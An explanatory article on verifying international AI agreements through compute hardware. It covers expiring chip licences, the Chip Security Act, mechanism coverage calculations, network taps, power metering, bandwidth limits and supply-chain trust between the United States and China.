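Signed reports of a chip's workload are still a proposal. In one version, the chip would regularly record a hash of the model it was training. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. The owner would later have to show inspectors a training run that produced the same fingerprints. The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing. But it lists one research problem as unsolved, which is how to check a workload's code when someone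 tries to disguise it.

In an agreement between rivals, it also matters who checks the reports. Nvidia's service relies on Nvidia's certificates and servers, so China would have to trust an American company to report honestly on American data centres. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei.

### Licences that expire

The most powerful proposal is a chip that stops working unless its licence is regularly renewed. A regulator would sign a licence naming the chip and a period, such as 90 days. Before starting work, the chip would check the signature and the date. Once the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new one.

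Expiring licences could stop chips that a country already has, which cutting off supplies cannot do. In the earlier example, a country cut off from new chips still had 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents a year later. With 90-day licences, all of those chips would stop working within three months if the mechanism held. The mechanism might fail, because the country would have the chips and could put its best engineers to work on breaking it.

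No major AI chip is known to have such a licence in 2026. Nvidia says its location service contains no kill switch. In 2025 Bill Foster, a US congressman, proposed rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

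Few governments would want to depend on chips that a foreign regulator could switch off. The RAND paper recommends caution with any mechanism that both checks and enforces the rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. China might accept a licence that it issued jointly with the United States, but would be much less likely to accept one that only Washington could renew.

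### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a more modest requirement. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters (2025). An early version, described by CSIS, would have required location verification within 180 days. The government would then have studied further features, such as tamper resistance or a way to slow chips down, and could have made them mandatory within two years.

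Newsroom America lists three ways to comply with the bill: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips themselves. The Center for AI Safety presents this flexibility as a benefit for data centres that have no internet connection. Because the bill does not require an on-chip mechanism, it could become law without putting a new feature in any chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers suggests that at least a basic version of tracking is feasible.

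By 4 December, the Act was due to be included in the annual defence bill alongside the MATCH Act, according to Faisal, but it was not yet law. It would apply to advanced chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover Chinese-made chips or the millions of chips in American data centres. China would care most about the chips in those data centres, and an agreement would have to cover them too.

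### Coverage

The reach of a mechanism can be expressed as a fraction:

coverage = computing power of chips with a working mechanism / computing power of all chips

Suppose the world starts with 100 units of computing power in old chips without the mechanism. Chipmakers add 80 units in the first year, 160 in the second and 320 in the third, and the old chips all stay in use. Every new chip made in the coalition, the states that accept an agreement's rules and apply them to the chips they make, carries the mechanism.

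| End of year | New units | Total units | Coverage if 4% of new chips come from outside the coalition | Coverage if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 | 43% | 36% |
| 2 | 160 | 340 | 68% | 56% |
| 3 | 320 | 660 | 81% | 68% |

In the third year of the 4% case, for example, coverage is 0.96 × 560 / 660, or 81%. The 4% is close to Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's in 2026, and the 20% represents a much larger Chinese industry.

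In the 4% case, old chips account for more of the gap than outside production does. They make up 100 of the 122 units without the mechanism after three years. These chips will eventually wear out, or engineers may be able to add some features to them. The Center for AI Safety says a software update is enough for location checks. In the 20% case, outside production accounts for more than half of the gap, and coverage can never rise above 80%.

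Only working mechanisms count toward coverage in the formula. If someone found a way to disable the mechanism in all the chips from the first year, coverage in the 4% case would immediately fall from 81% to 70%. A flaw in a design that every manufacturer shared could reduce it to zero.

### Why the global figure misleads

A high worldwide average can hide a lack of coverage in the country that matters most. Suppose one state outside the coalition makes all of the 4%, keeps the chips and cannot buy any from the coalition. If it also owned 10 of the 100 old units, it would have about 32 units after three years, none with the mechanism. Coverage would be 81% worldwide and 86% in the other countries, but zero in that state, so the mechanism would fail if its purpose were to reassure other countries about that state.

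Buyers' choices can widen the gap. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for location tracking. A government or company that objects to such features has a reason to choose a chip without them, even if that chip is slower.

If a tenth of the coalition's customers switched in the third year, and outside manufacturers could supply them, the number of new units without the mechanism would rise from 22 to 53. Global coverage would fall from 81% to 77%. That small drop would be misleading, because the customers who switched would probably include those with the most to hide.

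There is little risk of this now. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, so a foreign buyer who wanted to avoid Nvidia's tracking would have trouble getting enough Huawei chips. The risk will grow if Chinese output does, and an intrusive mechanism will drive away more buyers than a mild one. An honest company loses almost nothing by telling a regulator which country a chip is in, but it could lose the use of a whole data centre if its chips need a licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew.

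The simplest remedy would be for China to put equivalent features in its own chips. Buyers could then not avoid the features by choosing Huawei, and the two countries would bear the same burden. But China would have to agree, and American inspectors would need a way to verify that the features were there.

### What works on any maker's chips

Other kinds of verification depend much less on the chip. The RAND paper describes six approaches, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself if states fully developed it.

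| Approach | How it works | Does it matter who made the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | The chip records its own activity | Yes |
| Network taps | Attached devices copy data passing between chips | A little, since the strongest versions need redesigned parts next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure things like power use | A little, since inspectors must know how much power each type of chip needs |
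| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | No |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through spying, hacking and intercepted signals | No |

The last column, which is inferred from how the approaches work, suggests that a second chip industry would badly weaken only one of the six. That approach may be the most precise. The three that rely on people are the closest to ready, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around both on-chip features and attached devices until engineers make substantial progress.

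Inspectors could use power meters to look for undeclared work on an unfamiliar chip. They would rerun samples of the owner's declared work to confirm the declarations, then add up the power that all the declared work should have used. If it came to 8 megawatts and the site was drawing 10, a fifth of its power would be unexplained. The result would be only as reliable as the inspectors' knowledge of the chips, so they would probably want to test some Ascends themselves.

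The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a design based on network taps:

1. Devices on the cables copy the data that passes between servers and compute hashes of it.
2. The inspecting state receives the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The owner enters the data into a sealed computer system inside the site, which checks that it matches the hashes and whether the work was allowed.
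5. The inspectors learn only the answer to the question that both sides agreed in advance.

The design needs no new feature in the AI chips, so it could work with Nvidia's or Huawei's. The draft's goal is a system that states could install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

The taps do not have to catch every violation immediately. If they had a 1% chance of detecting a forbidden training run on any given day, they would have a 63% chance over 100 days (1 − 0.99^100). A government that badly wanted to avoid exposure might not accept that risk. But a mismatch could also come from a software fault or a cosmic ray, so the two sides would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches before either accused the other of cheating.

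Scher and Thiergart propose an even simpler restriction, a limit on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. It could not easily join other groups in a large training run, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the model's weights.

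Exchanging training updates takes far more data than sending out tokens. Suppose the group produces 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second, and inspectors allow ten times that, or 4 megabytes a second. Updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once at the allowed rate would take about 14 hours, and training normally requires many thousands of such exchanges. A cheater could compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit would have to account for improvements in both methods.

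Scher and Thiergart also think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. The processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip connected to. It would sit inside a case that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with the case.

Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These methods work the same way regardless of who made the chips. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing this immediately, and that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

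All of these methods require permission to enter the data centre, and none can find a data centre that inspectors do not know about. If China refused inspectors at its fabs, it would probably refuse network taps too. The RAND paper describes intelligence gathering as the approach a state might be able to carry out alone.

### Trusting the other side's factories

If China did agree to put a location check or a workload log in every Ascend chip, American inspectors would want to know that the feature was present and that nobody could switch it off. China would want the same assurance about Nvidia's chips, and also that they had no hidden functions, such as a way to copy data or shut the chips down.

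Looking at the finished chip is not enough to find a hidden circuit. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. At the density of TSMC's 5 nm node, a hidden circuit with 10,000 transistors would occupy a square less than 9 micrometres on a side, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair.

Inspectors could compare a chip with its design. The manufacturer would give them the design files, perhaps inside a secure computer system that protected its trade secrets. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, strip them layer by layer, photograph the circuits and use software to look for differences. The RAND paper lists matching scanned layouts to designs as an open research problem. Inspectors would also have to understand the design, since it could include a harmful circuit.

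Stripping a chip destroys it, so inspectors could examine only a sample. If a manufacturer had altered 5% of its chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including an altered chip (1 − 0.95^60). If it had altered only the few hundred chips meant for one military site, a sample of 60 would almost certainly miss them.

If the factory loads private keys into the chips, it can keep copies and later use them to forge signed reports or answers about a chip's location. No photograph would reveal this. Chips that generated their own keys would reduce the risk, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the circuit generating them does not produce predictable keys.

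Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied possible attacks from design through production and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips that would do the most damage if compromised. Neutral organisations could do the checks, and manufacturers could share data in ways that protected their secrets. The researchers would also like engineers to develop open designs for the main security features, which chipmakers could adopt and both sides could study before production began.

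*A system overview* is more pessimistic. It assumes that a state should never trust foreign-made processors, even after inspecting them. In its design, separate devices from different supply chains monitor the same cable and compute the same hashes. If the hashes from an American device and a Chinese one differ, something is wrong with at least one of the devices. A state needs to trust only its own device, not the other side's or the AI chip.

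This approach is more promising for the next few years, because a device that only copies and hashes data is far simpler than an AI chip, and both countries could probably make their own. But it requires constant physical security. The draft calls for cameras, sensors or guards, because seals and tamper-proof cases alone would probably not stop a government that can work on the hardware unobserved.
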